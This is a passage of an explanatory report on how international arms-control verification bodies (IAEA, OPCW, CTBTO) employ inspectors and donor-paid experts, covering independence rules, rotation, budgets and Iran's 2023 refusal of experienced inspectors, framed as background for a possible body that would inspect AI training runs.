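# Seconded or directly hired experts in international verification bodies, and the choice for AI inspectors

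## How verification bodies can employ experts

Arms control treaties often create an international body to check whether member states comply. The body needs people who can audit a reactor's nuclear material accounts, recognise the ingredients of a nerve agent or find the traces of an underground explosion. Many people with these skills work for governments, national laboratories or companies. The body can hire experts directly, take experts whom a government pays or lends, or train experts who keep their jobs at home and call them up for inspections. The choice affects whom the experts answer to, whether inspected states trust them, how current their skills are and how much knowledge the body loses when they leave. An international body that inspected AI training runs (the computations, often on many thousands of chips, that companies use to make AI models) would face the same choice. Three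 existing bodies have decades of experience with this choice.

### What the three bodies check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. According to the IAEA's overview of this work, its inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, verify the stock of material, take environmental samples, apply seals and install cameras. The IAEA quotes one inspector, Pablo Alvarez Casado, as saying that the purpose of a visit is to verify that what the state declared "is indeed correct". In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

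The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its permanent staff, the technical secretariat, includes the inspectors. The secretariat verifies the destruction of declared stockpiles, inspects military and industrial sites, and monitors trade in listed chemicals. Staff also train for rarer missions, such as investigating alleged chemical attacks, according to OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, part of a stock that the Assad government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

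The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, relies mostly on instruments. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* provides for 321 stations that record seismic waves, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive material. Inspectors go to a site only when a state requests an inspection. A team of up to 40 may then search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, which can be extended by 70 days. The treaty has not entered into force, so a Preparatory Commission runs the stations and has only rehearsed inspections.

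Verification bodies with different workloads need different kinds of staffing. The IAEA has enough routine inspections to keep a standing inspectorate busy all year. A test-ban inspection might happen once in a decade or never, but if one were called, it would need dozens of specialists within days.

### Four questions, four arrangements

To understand how a verification body employs an expert, it helps to ask who selects the expert, who pays them, who gives them instructions, and where they go afterwards. Job titles are a poor guide because organisations use the same titles for different arrangements.

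| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who gives instructions | Where the expert goes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The body, from open applications | The body, from its regular budget | The body | Anywhere; no employer holds a post open |
| Donor-paid staff | The body, usually from candidates whom the donor state offers | The donor state, fully or partly | The body | Often an employer in the donor state |
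| Government secondment | The government offers a person; the body accepts or declines | The body, the government or both | The body, though the government still controls the person's later career | Back to the lending employer |
| Call-up roster | States or the body nominate; the head of the body picks each team | The home employer between inspections; terms vary during one | The body during an inspection, the home employer at other times | Back to the home job after each inspection |

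Verification bodies normally hire experts directly. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) defines regular staff as those appointed through the agency's standard recruitment procedure, on contracts of at least a year, and paid from the regular budget, which member states must fund under an agreed scale. The OPCW also hires its inspectors directly, but limits their total years of service.

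States fund donor-paid staff through voluntary extrabudgetary contributions. These staff include the IAEA's cost-free experts and its junior professional officers. Sixteen member states have arrangements to fund junior professional officers, of whom there were 57 between June 2023 and June 2025. The wider UN term for people whom governments or others supply without charge is "gratis personnel".

Secondment means that a government or other employer lends a person for a fixed time. The IAEA has long had the power to use it. *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) allowed the Director General to appoint staff either directly or on secondment. They also let the agency reimburse the home employer for keeping up a seconded person's health insurance and pension. Staff who chose this arrangement could not join the UN pension fund. They built up pension rights at home while working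 in Vienna, which kept them financially tied to their home employer.

Experts on a roster never leave their home employers for long. Under the test-ban protocol, states nominate their own people as inspectors, and the Director-General may nominate secretariat staff. The Director-General then chooses each team from the resulting list.

The four arrangements can overlap. For example, a national laboratory can second a scientist whose salary its government continues to pay, which makes the scientist both seconded and donor-paid. Consultants do not fit well into any of the four. The IAEA had 280 consultants under regular-budget contracts in June 2025, each with a defined task and an end date, and it does not count them as staff.

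### The rule against outside instructions

The drafters of these treaties wanted experts to take instructions only from the verification body, whoever selected and paid them. Their model was Article 100 of the United Nations Charter. Under it, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other authority outside the organisation, and every member state undertakes not to try to influence them. A person who works on these terms is an international civil servant. The United Nations' *Article 100*, a chapter in the UN's record of its own practice, treats this independence as a continuing responsibility that lasts throughout a person's service.

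The verification treaties repeat the rule against outside instructions with small changes of wording, some of which matter for inspectors. Article VII of the IAEA Statute bars instructions from "any source external to the Agency", a phrase wide enough to cover a company or a university as well as a ministry. It also obliges staff to keep industrial secrets that they learn on duty. *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the ban to "the inspectors and the other members of the staff", so OPCW inspectors are staff. CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023) lists inspectors, inspection assistants and staff separately, probably because an inspector whom a state has nominated to the roster may not belong to the secretariat, and a rule for staff alone would not cover that person.

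The IAEA's 1975 regulations show what the rule meant in practice. Staff had to put all their working time at the Director General's disposal and swear an oath to act "with the interests of the Agency only in view". They could vote but not otherwise take part in politics. They could not accept pay, gifts or honours from a government without the Director General's approval, which was to be given only in exceptional cases. The only standing exemption was for war service. Their duty of discretion continued after they left. The regulations governed conduct and did not require staff to give up "their national sentiments or their political and religious convictions".

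Seconded officials came under the same regulations and swore the same oath as direct hires, because the regulations treated them as members of the secretariat. On paper, therefore, both take instructions from the same source. They differ in selection, pension and next job, and a government can use all of these to influence an official without issuing an instruction. An official who will return to a ministry in two years knows which findings the ministry would dislike without being told. Whether officials actually give way to such pressure is an empirical question that treaty texts cannot answer.

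### Competence first, then geography

Article 101 of the UN Charter makes the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in recruiting staff. It then calls for "due regard" to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. The Charter deliberately ranks competence above geography, and the IAEA's founders made that ranking explicit by placing geography "subject to" competence.

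The treaties add different criteria. The IAEA Statute also gives weight to members' contributions to the agency, so a large contributor has some claim to posts. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties allow only citizens of member states to serve, which gives governments a reason to join but excludes experts from states that have not. The test-ban treaty lists professional expertise and experience first among the qualities it seeks. All three treaties call for a small staff, though the IAEA Statute applies this only to permanent staff, which leaves more room for people on fixed terms.

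In practice, the IAEA's professional staff are unevenly spread across regions. In June 2025, nationals of 108 of its 180 member states held regular professional posts, and Western Europeans held a third of those posts. The agency compares each region's staff with its share of the regular budget, and on that measure the Far East was 52 people short and North America was 31 short. Each professional vacancy drew 142 applications on average over the two years to June 2025, so a shortage of applicants does not by itself explain the imbalance. But about 90 per cent of applications from developing countries came from 44 of the 118 developing countries that produced any.

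Recruiting from many countries helps a verification body staff its inspections, in addition to being fair to members. The test-ban protocol bars nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state from the inspection team. If a body's seismologists all came from two or three countries, it could be unable to staff an inspection of one of them.

### Two meanings of "secondment"

UN vacancy notices often use "secondment" differently, to mean a staff member's move from one UN organisation to another. The agreement for such moves, WHO's *Inter-Organization Agreement concerning Transfer, Secondment or Loan of Staff* (2012), distinguishes these three forms by the person's link to the old employer.

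- In a transfer, the person has no right to return.
- In a secondment, normally for up to two years, the receiving organisation pays the person and applies its own rules, while the person keeps the right to go back.
- In a loan, normally for up to one year, the receiving organisation supervises the work but the old employer's rules still apply.

In a "secondment" within the UN system, a person moves from one international employer to another and must refuse national instructions in both jobs. No government lends the person. The United Nations' *Inter-Organization Agreement concerning Transfer, Secondment or loan of Staff* lists loans of personnel from outside the UN system under a separate heading. Figures on secondment within the UN system are therefore weak evidence about officials whom governments lend.

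The UN inter-agency agreement shows what a right of return involves. If the receiving organisation dismisses a seconded person, the old employer decides for itself whether to dismiss them too. When the secondment ends, the receiving organisation sends the old employer an appraisal of the person's performance and conduct. This is routine between two UN agencies, but it would be more delicate if the old employer were a government and the appraisal covered inspections of that government's allies.

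### Four tests, and an inspector who passes only one of them

The arrangements can be compared on four tests. The first is loyalty, which means that the expert acts only on the body's instructions and in its interest. The second is impartiality, which means that the expert would reach the same finding on the same facts whichever state or company was under inspection, and that the inspected parties have good reason to believe this. Their belief matters because a verification body relies mostly on its credibility. If a state can plausibly dismiss a finding as the work of a rival's engineer, the finding loses much of its force even when it is correct.

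Skills currency is how closely an expert's skills match present practice in the field. Skills go out of date faster in some fields than in others. Someone who learned to account for uranium ten years ago probably still can, but knowledge of how companies train AI models may be outdated within a year or two. Knowledge loss occurs when people leave without passing on institutional knowledge, which is what the body has learned from experience. An inspector may know, for example, that one plant's books show the same harmless discrepancy every spring. Short terms of service tend to keep skills current but increase knowledge loss, and long terms tend to do the reverse.

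Loyalty and impartiality are different, though they look similar. A hypothetical inspector, Duarte, illustrates the difference. She is a citizen of country A and spent twelve years there with a company that makes uranium-enrichment equipment. The IAEA hires her directly. She resigns from the company, takes no money from home and swears the oath sincerely. The agency then proposes to send her to an enrichment plant in country B, a rival of A, whose operator competes with her old company.

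Officials in B worry that Duarte will recognise a design detail and remember it after her contract ends, or that she will read an ambiguous discrepancy less kindly than someone from outside the industry would. They have no complaint about her conduct, and she fully passes the test of loyalty, but they still have grounds to distrust her. Her terms of employment cannot remove those grounds, because they come from her nationality and her work history, and that work history is also why she is good at the job.

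In another version of the story, Duarte comes from country C, which is neutral, and has never worked for a competitor. But C's energy ministry has seconded her, and each month it asks her what she has seen and she tells it. Country B readily accepts her because her nationality and career raise no suspicion, and it doesn't know that she is disloyal to the verification body.

An oath, a salary from the body and a ban on outside pay are meant to keep inspectors loyal to the body. When a state distrusts a particular person, the treaties rely on designation, the procedure by which a state accepts or refuses named inspectors. The IAEA designates its inspectors after consulting the state concerned. Under the test-ban protocol, a state has 30 days to refuse a proposed inspector and can later object to one it has already accepted, in both cases without giving a reason. The ban on nationals of the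 two states most concerned would not exclude an inspector from a third country who had worked for a competitor, but a state could object to that person by name. To prevent abuse of this power, a state that has received notice of an inspection may no longer seek to remove anyone named in the inspection mandate.

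## IAEA inspectors: hired directly and paid from the regular budget

The IAEA recruits its inspectors in open competition and pays them only from the dues that all members owe. They work in the Department of Safeguards, which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Donor states pay some of the specialists who work alongside them. Under these terms, inspectors do not depend on any single government for their pay, and many safeguards staff have been able to stay beyond the usual seven years, but a state has still turned experienced inspectors away.

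### From vacancy notice to first inspection

The agency advertises inspector posts online, verifies applicants' degrees and work history, and checks the references of those it is seriously considering. Filling a vacancy takes six to nine months on average after the closing date, according to *Professional staff*, an IAEA guide for applicants.

The IAEA can attract applicants more easily than it can find people who know uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, the two processes that can yield material for a bomb. In 2004 it rated fewer than 10 per cent of applicants for inspector posts as well qualified, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. IAEA officials told the GAO that only a limited number of countries had people with this knowledge and the required six years' experience. The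 agency may therefore have far fewer suitable candidates than the number of applications suggests.

New inspectors must complete an introductory course on the nuclear fuel cycle, the agency's responsibilities and inspection skills, according to IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, a vacancy notice. Another notice, IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), required recruits to be available for six months of continuous training from March to August 2026. The agency assigns each recruit either to a regional division or to its Office for Verification in Iran. Member states provide some of the training. Germany, for example, trains IAEA inspectors to work in enrichment plants, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024).

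IAEA officials told GAO in 2005 that inspectors usually needed one to two years to become fully capable. A first contract runs for three years, so an inspector may spend a third to two-thirds of it learning the job.

The IAEA designates inspectors after hiring them. Its 1961 rules for inspectors treat designation as assignment to a particular task, separate from recruitment, so the agency alone decides whom it employs, even though a state can refuse to receive an inspector.

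### Seven years for some, a career for others

After the first three years, the agency can extend an inspector's contract, up to a total that the IAEA tells applicants "shall normally be seven years". The agency calls this policy rotation, although staff leave the agency rather than move between posts within it. The policy is looser than a tenure cap, a limit on total years of service, because "normally" allows exceptions.

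*Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (Zhang and Inomata, 2012) was written for the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews the management of UN bodies. It reported that a normal tour at the time lasted five years, with up to two more in exceptional cases. To keep someone longer, the Director General could grant a long-term appointment, made in five-year terms that could continue until retirement. An advisory panel discussed candidates twice a year, and the Director General approved about 20 to 25 people after each meeting.

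The staff rules allowed a long-term appointment if the agency needed "continuity in essential functions" or had another compelling reason. Candidates needed an excellent record, and the agency also had to consider whether their technical knowledge would stay useful throughout their expected service.

Successive Directors General informally kept long-term appointments to about 40 per cent of professional staff, but the share varied by department. In November 2011, 54 per cent of the 419 professionals in the Department of Safeguards held long-term appointments, compared with 18 per cent in the departments for nuclear energy, science, safety and technical cooperation. The difference suggests that the agency's managers thought long service was more important in verification than in other technical work, although the safeguards figure includes analysts and other specialists as well as inspectors.

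The informal ceiling could produce arbitrary results. Zhang and Inomata heard of two equally competent staff members, both of whom the agency needed. One received a long-term appointment and the other had to leave, and nobody gave a convincing reason for the choice. The reviewers wanted the agency to apply its criteria consistently and document its decisions, but they did not object to rotation itself.

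Rotation brings in people who have recently worked in laboratories and nuclear plants, which helps inspectors keep up with the technical staff whose work they check. It also lets the agency change its mix of skills without waiting for retirements. Zhang and Inomata listed three drawbacks: the loss of institutional memory, the difficulty of attracting good candidates to insecure jobs, and the risk that people who know they will leave feel less loyalty than career staff. The agency calculated that employing one person for fourteen years cost €76,000 more than employing two people in succession for seven years each.

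Hiring inspectors directly for a limited term weakens a home government's influence over their next job but does not remove it. Unlike a seconded official, a directly hired inspector who leaves after seven years has no post waiting at home and must look for work, perhaps often with a government or nuclear company there. The IAEA presents the return of trained nationals as a benefit to member states. A long-term appointment weakens the home government's influence further, because an inspector who expects to retire from the agency has little reason to please a future employer.

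In practice, rotation removed few people. About 9 per cent of professional staff left in 2011, most of them to retire. Fewer than 34 people, under 3.6 per cent of the staff, left because of rotation.

### Why donors may not pay for inspections

The IAEA pays for inspections and inspectors' salaries only from its regular budget. Officials told GAO in 2024 that extrabudgetary contributions are voluntary, so the agency cannot rely on them for its core work. These contributions can pay for computer systems, training and temporary staff who are not inspectors.

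The rule also protects the inspectors' independence, although the officials did not give this as a reason. In 2022 the United States paid about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, but it gave about 64 per cent of the voluntary cash that went to safeguards ($17.6 million of $27.4 million). If voluntary cash could pay inspectors, one government would fund most of the resulting posts and could end them by declining to give again. A state under inspection could then reasonably question whether those inspectors were independent of that government.

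This protection keeps the inspectorate smaller, because donors may not pay inspectors and the regular budget therefore limits how many the agency can employ. Member states have held that budget to "zero real growth" since the 1980s, which means it generally rises only to cover inflation. They have made occasional exceptions, such as a real increase of 10 per cent approved in 2003 and spread over several years. Meanwhile, the number of facilities and other locations where the agency applies safeguards grew from 923 at the end of 2004 to more than 1,300 in 2022.

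Even the allowance for inflation can fall short. The budget for 2022 and 2023 assumed price rises of 1.7 per cent a year, but the agency lost 11 per cent of its purchasing power between July 2021 and October 2022. The Director General asked for a 9.9 per cent adjustment for 2023, and member states approved 4.9 per cent.

The agency has partly replaced inspectors' time with remote monitoring and unannounced random inspections. Inspectors spent fewer days in the field on some activities in 2011 than in 2010, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2013). IAEA officials said that these methods made up for the difference.

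States also do not always pay their compulsory dues on time. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the agency's board that members owed €250 million in overdue contributions. He warned that without payment by mid-August the agency would be unable to pay its staff, according to Defense One's *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026). Matthew Sharp, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT, thought it very likely that the United States was a main cause of the shortfall. The regular-budget rule funds inspectors' pay from compulsory dues instead of voluntary contributions, but a large contributor can still put that pay at risk by withholding its dues.

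### Turnover and long service in 2025

On 1 June 2025 the IAEA had 1,335 regular professional posts across its whole secretariat, including inspectors. Of these, 199 (15 per cent) were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier. The agency attributed the rise to budget constraints, which had delayed recruitment.

Over those two years 249 people left and the agency made only 175 appointments. That is about 125 departures a year from a staff of 1,136, or about 11 per cent. If that rate held, people would stay for about nine years on average. But that average could include two very different groups, since it would also be nine years if 60 per cent of recruits left after five years and 40 per cent stayed for fifteen.

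The agency also forecast that 360 of the 1,136 would leave within seven years: 277 would reach retirement age and 83 already held their final contracts. More may leave, because the forecast excludes resignations and people whose current contracts may turn out to be their last. The forecast averages about 51 departures a year, well under half the recent rate.

The forecast confirms that seven years is not a strict limit, because under a strict limit all 1,136 would have to leave within seven years. It is little evidence of how long people have served, since someone who joined at 58 and someone who joined at 35 can retire on the same day. In 2011 the agency expected 58 per cent of its regular professionals (550 of 950) to leave within seven years, compared with 32 per cent in 2025. More staff may now hold contracts that the agency can extend, or the agency may have changed how it counts. The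 stronger evidence of long service among safeguards staff is still that 54 per cent held long-term appointments in 2011.

### The retirements that GAO warned about in 2005

Long service creates a risk that many inspectors who joined together can also retire together. In 2005 GAO warned of "a looming human capital crisis" in safeguards. Of the 75 senior inspectors and high-level managers, 38 were due to retire within five years. Those 38 included several enrichment experts, when the agency needed more of them to look for secret programmes.

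The agency's own rules made the problem worse. It often started recruiting a replacement only after a post had fallen vacant, and hiring took six months on average. The new expert then needed another year or two to learn the job. Staff also had to retire at 62. In 2003 the agency asked the United States for a specialist in analysing environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. It then refused to hire the person the United States proposed, because that person was already 62. The United States instead paid for the same expert to advise the agency as a part-time consultant, which cost more.

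The warning led to some changes. In 2006 and 2007, the US State Department worked with the IAEA to convene an international panel that made more than 100 recommendations on staffing. According to GAO's follow-up record, there was agreement by February 2010 to raise the retirement age, and the agency was working to put this into effect. Zhang and Inomata found that the average time from advertising a post to approving an appointment fell from 45 weeks in 2008 to 23 weeks in 2011. In August 2010, the Department of Safeguards produced its first long-term strategic plan.

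When GAO reviewed safeguards again in 2013, retirement was not one of the two critical challenges it identified. The IAEA seems to have come through the wave of retirements without an obvious failure, though that doesn't measure how much knowledge the retiring inspectors took with them. Another 30 people in the Department of Safeguards are due to reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027.

### Iran's refusal of experienced inspectors

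A state that doubts an inspector's impartiality can object to that inspector's designation. Under the standard safeguards agreement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the agency must obtain a state's consent to each inspector it designates. The state may object when the agency proposes someone or at any later time, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the 35-state Board of Governors. The agreement provides only for "appropriate action" by the Board and prescribes no penalty.

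Iran used this right in 2010, when it objected to two inspectors who had recently worked there, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints new head of inspections*. On 16 September 2023, Grossi (2023) announced in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that Iran had gone much further, withdrawing the designation of several experienced inspectors soon after removing another. They had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. The decision removed about a third of the core group of inspectors for Iran, according to the IAEA (2023). The agency acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted the move, but said it severely affected inspections.

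Iran withdrew the designations of eight inspectors, including French and German nationals, according to a diplomatic source cited in Persian Heritage's *Iran’s Exclusion of Inspectors ‘Extreme, Unjustified,’ UN Watchdog Says*. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that Iran's foreign ministry called this retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Those four governments had recently sponsored a move against Iran at the IAEA's board, according to the Iranian news agency Tasnim's *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, later accused the inspectors themselves of having "politically oriented agendas", according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

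If the foreign ministry's explanation is right, Iran punished French and German inspectors for their governments' decisions, in which they had no part. Eslami instead blamed the inspectors' own conduct, which would be more serious, but the reports of his charge mention no evidence of a biased finding. Iran may also have had an unstated motive. Inspectors who know enrichment best are the most likely to notice something wrong in an enrichment plant, so a state with something to hide would want to remove them first. The known facts fit both retaliation and concealment, and the agreement lets a state object to inspectors without proving bias or misconduct.

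If France or Germany had paid these inspectors' salaries, Iran could have called them employees of the governments it was quarrelling with. Direct hire by the IAEA removed that argument, but it could not settle the dispute, because Iran's complaint was not about who paid the inspectors, and Iran could still object to their nationality.

Replacing the eight inspectors was harder than the agreement's wording suggests. They made up a third of the agency's most experienced group, though Eslami pointed out in December 2023 that Iran still accepted 120 inspectors, according to Iran International. People who understand enrichment come from a limited number of countries, including France and Germany, which both enrich uranium commercially, so a state that refuses inspectors from a few countries can exclude much of the available expertise. Grossi called the loss a "very serious blow" to the agency's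 work, according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

The agency spent the next year trying to reverse the decision. In November 2024 Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, according to the IAEA (2024). The dispute about individual inspectors became secondary in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. By the end of that month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran suspended cooperation, then allowed inspectors back to undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Another war began on 28 February 2026, with new strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

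By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency could not account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran said talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks. At this stage the obstacle was a lack of access for all inspectors, whatever their nationality or contract.

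Iran also sent the agency a letter objecting to a US offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme and stressing that the agency's work must stay confidential. The agency's staff rules already forbid inspectors to sell what they know, but an inspected state cannot be sure that every inspector will obey them.

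## IAEA cost-free experts: chosen from donor candidates and paid by donor states

Donor states cannot pay the IAEA's inspectors, but they can pay many of the specialists who work alongside them. These specialists maintain cameras and seals, analyse samples, write software and search public sources for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Some are cost-free experts, and others are junior professional officers, who are starting their careers. The donor proposes candidates and pays for the one the agency selects. The agency's rules give the donor little power over an expert during a contract, but the donor has a say in whether the contract continues.

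Most of this help comes through member state support programmes, in which governments give the safeguards department cash, equipment, research, training and people beyond their compulsory dues. The United States set up the first in 1977. According to GAO, member states believed the agency should carry out inspections and leave research to them. By January 2026, 23 countries and the European Commission had programmes.

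### From request to job offer

IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019), a guide for member states, sets out how a donor-paid expert joins the staff:

1. The agency identifies a need and writes to possible donors, enclosing a job description and a rough estimate of the cost. A state may also volunteer to fund an expert. The agency then checks that its programme needs one before it sends a formal request.
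2. A state that is willing to pay runs its own application process and proposes at least three qualified candidates.
3. The candidates apply through the agency's online system. The agency checks that they are eligible and interviews those who are.
4. The agency tells the donor the result and estimates what the chosen person will cost.
5. The donor sends a formal pledge and the money.
6. Once the money has arrived, the agency offers the candidate the job.

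In the United States, an office at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government laboratory in New York State, collects applications, evaluates them and sends approved candidates to Vienna, according to the laboratory's recruiting page, *Cost-Free Experts*. A committee in Washington approves the funding. Its members come from the Departments of State, Energy and Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the laboratory's *About the International Safeguards Project Office*.

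This procedure gives the agency much less choice than open recruitment does. The agency sees every application for an ordinary vacancy, but for a donor-paid post it may see only three, after a government has removed the rest. A government could drop a strong candidate it considered too independent without the agency knowing. The agency can still refuse the candidates it is offered, as it did in 2003 when the United States proposed a specialist who had passed the retirement age.

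Brookhaven also tells applicants not to mention security clearances in their documents. It gives no reason, but one effect is that the agency cannot learn from those documents whether a candidate has held a clearance, which an inspected state might well want to know.

The donor pays before the agency makes an offer, so the donor cannot easily punish unwelcome work by stopping the expert's salary partway through the contract. Advance payment also keeps the agency from hiring someone whose pay never arrives, a real risk when its largest members are late even with their compulsory dues.

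### Types A, B and C

The agency uses three kinds of contract for cost-free experts, and it negotiates with the donor over which one to use.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The donor | The donor | The donor and the IAEA |
| Who pays the expert | The IAEA, with the donor's money | The donor, directly | The donor and the IAEA share the costs |
| Contract | Staff appointment by the Director General | Special service agreement | Special service agreement |
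| First term | One to two years | Up to two years | Up to two years |
| Longest total service | Seven years, counting all earlier IAEA service | Three years | Three years |
| Authority over the expert | The Director General, under the staff rules | The terms of the agreement | The terms of the agreement |
| May see Safeguards Confidential information | Yes, if the job requires it | No | No |

The agency also uses special service agreements for consultants, who are not staff. For types B and C, the donor may put forward a single expert. Type C is for experts from developing countries whose currency cannot be freely exchanged, so that a government without enough dollars or euros can still contribute someone.

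The 2019 guide appears to be the current edition. In November 2026, Brookhaven still described the same three types to American applicants and said type A was the most common.

Type A experts have the strongest obligations to the agency. They serve under the Director General's authority and may not seek or accept instructions from any government, including the one that funds them. They are the only cost-free experts who may see information marked Safeguards Confidential, which includes what states tell the agency in confidence about their nuclear plants. The agency bases this restriction on the secrecy provisions of its safeguards agreements. In practice, a donor that wants its expert to work closely on verification must let that person become an international civil servant.

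A type A expert may not manage or supervise staff, represent the agency, or make policy or decisions. Such an expert could not, for example, run the section that evaluates Iran or decide how the agency should respond to a suspicious finding. Like the UN's limits on gratis personnel, these restrictions keep donors from buying control of an international body's work.

The restrictions are less effective against technical influence. For example, an expert who designed the software that ranks documents for the agency's analysts would make no decisions about any state, but the ranking would affect which documents the analysts read first and which they never reach. A bias in the software, deliberate or not, would be harder to notice than a biased decision by a manager. The best protection is probably for regular staff to understand and test what the expert has built.

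Reporting lines give some further protection. Each American expert agrees a detailed work plan with a supervisor at the agency and sends that supervisor a report every quarter. The supervisor passes the reports to the IAEA office that coordinates the support programmes. A US liaison office attached to the American mission in Vienna regularly sends Washington information about the tasks that the United States funds. Donors reasonably want to know whether their money is producing results, and the agency has to satisfy them without disclosing what the experts know about particular states.

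### The donor's say over renewals

These rules are weakest at the end of each contract. The agency can extend a type A appointment only if the department still needs the work, the expert has performed satisfactorily and the donor agrees. The guide does not limit the donor's grounds for refusing.

An expert who started on a two-year contract and then received one-year extensions would need the donor's agreement to five extensions to reach the seven-year limit. Each time, the government could end the expert's service by declining to pay, without issuing any instruction. An expert who wanted to stay in Vienna could guess which conclusions would make the next renewal harder.

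Directly hired staff also face renewals, but they need to satisfy only the agency. The difference matters most when an expert's work involves the donor's interests, for example when a donor-paid analyst studies one of the donor's allies. A government has much less reason to interfere with an expert who repairs cameras.

A donor state can block an expert's extension but cannot force one, because the IAEA must also want the expert to stay. The IAEA can sometimes move a valued expert to a regular post, which ends the dependence on the donor. But budget constraints have delayed recruitment to regular posts, which makes this option less certain.

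The agency could reduce the problem by asking donors to commit at the start to the whole expected period. A pooled fund would reduce it further, because no single government would decide on renewals. In January 2026 the safeguards department said it was exploring a fund or similar mechanism to receive voluntary contributions, partly to make its income more predictable. The mechanism would be for innovation projects and would also take money from private companies, which could create the same problem if the agency inspected those companies' plants.

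### Fifty-nine people and a small group of donors

GAO reports that donors' voluntary cash contributions covered the salaries of 35 cost-free experts and 24 junior professional officers in safeguards in 2022. Their work included nuclear fuel cycle analysis, training and data evaluation. The count probably excludes type B experts, whom donors pay directly. If the Department of Safeguards was still about as large as in 2011, donors were paying for very roughly one in eight of its professionals.

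Junior professional officers usually stay for two years and work under a senior colleague. The donor covers the full cost. In 2023 the United States advertised for a junior engineer to work on instruments that measure nuclear material without damaging it. Applicants needed a degree and two years' experience, and they had to be US citizens because the State Department was paying, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Associate NDA Systems Engineer JPO at the IAEA* (2023). The engineer would join the IAEA's staff, with a tax-free salary of about $74,000, a pension, health insurance and a paid move back to the United States at the end.

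In November 2026 the United States was filling five more of these junior posts, all at the stage where Brookhaven National Laboratory evaluates candidates before the agency sees them. Brookhaven's *Junior Professional Officers* lists typical work, including testing surveillance equipment and collecting public information that may help reveal undeclared nuclear activities. Junior staff therefore do some work that bears directly on whether the agency suspects a state.

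The support programmes depend heavily on a few governments. In 2022 the agency had 410 active support tasks, each a specific piece of help it had requested from a member. The United States had accepted 105, or 26 per cent. The European Commission came next with 35, followed by France with 29, the United Kingdom with 28, Japan with 26 and Germany with 24. Russia had accepted 12 and China 3.

The United States' share of support tasks was close to its share of the regular budget, about a quarter. The United States and China together account for 45 per cent of that budget, according to Carlson and Tilemann (2026) in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, which would put China's share at about a fifth. Yet China had taken on less than 1 per cent of the support tasks.

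These figures count tasks, which may be laboratory studies or pieces of equipment as well as people, so they do not show how many of the 35 experts were American. The agency's published tables of staff by nationality do not show this either, because they cover only regular-budget posts. Americans paid for by the United States would therefore not reduce North America's shortfall in those tables. Member states can look up general information about cost-free experts and junior officers on a portal the agency runs for them, but the public cannot easily check the balance of nationalities.

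### Whether donors shape the agency's priorities

Some specialists think this dependence has affected what the agency does. Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, wrote in *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (2016), a study of the agency's finances, that voluntary money and seconded experts fill gaps but "distort planning and prioritization". Findlay wanted member states to move all core activities into the regular budget.

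Carlson, who once ran Australia's safeguards office, and Tilemann describe how the distortion can arise. The large Western contributors spent decades holding down the regular budgets of UN bodies, and some of them paid separately for programmes they considered vital. A government can therefore refuse a general increase, which would help every programme, and then choose which programmes to fund. Carlson and Tilemann warn that this may give donors "disproportionate influence" and weaken the agency's neutral character.

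The main reply is that the agency decides what it needs and donors only respond. The US support programme acts on official requests from the safeguards department, and the department has a detailed process for choosing its priorities. For IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), its current list, the department consulted staff in all its divisions. Section heads and directors then ranked the proposals by five criteria:

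- how much the new capability would strengthen safeguards findings;
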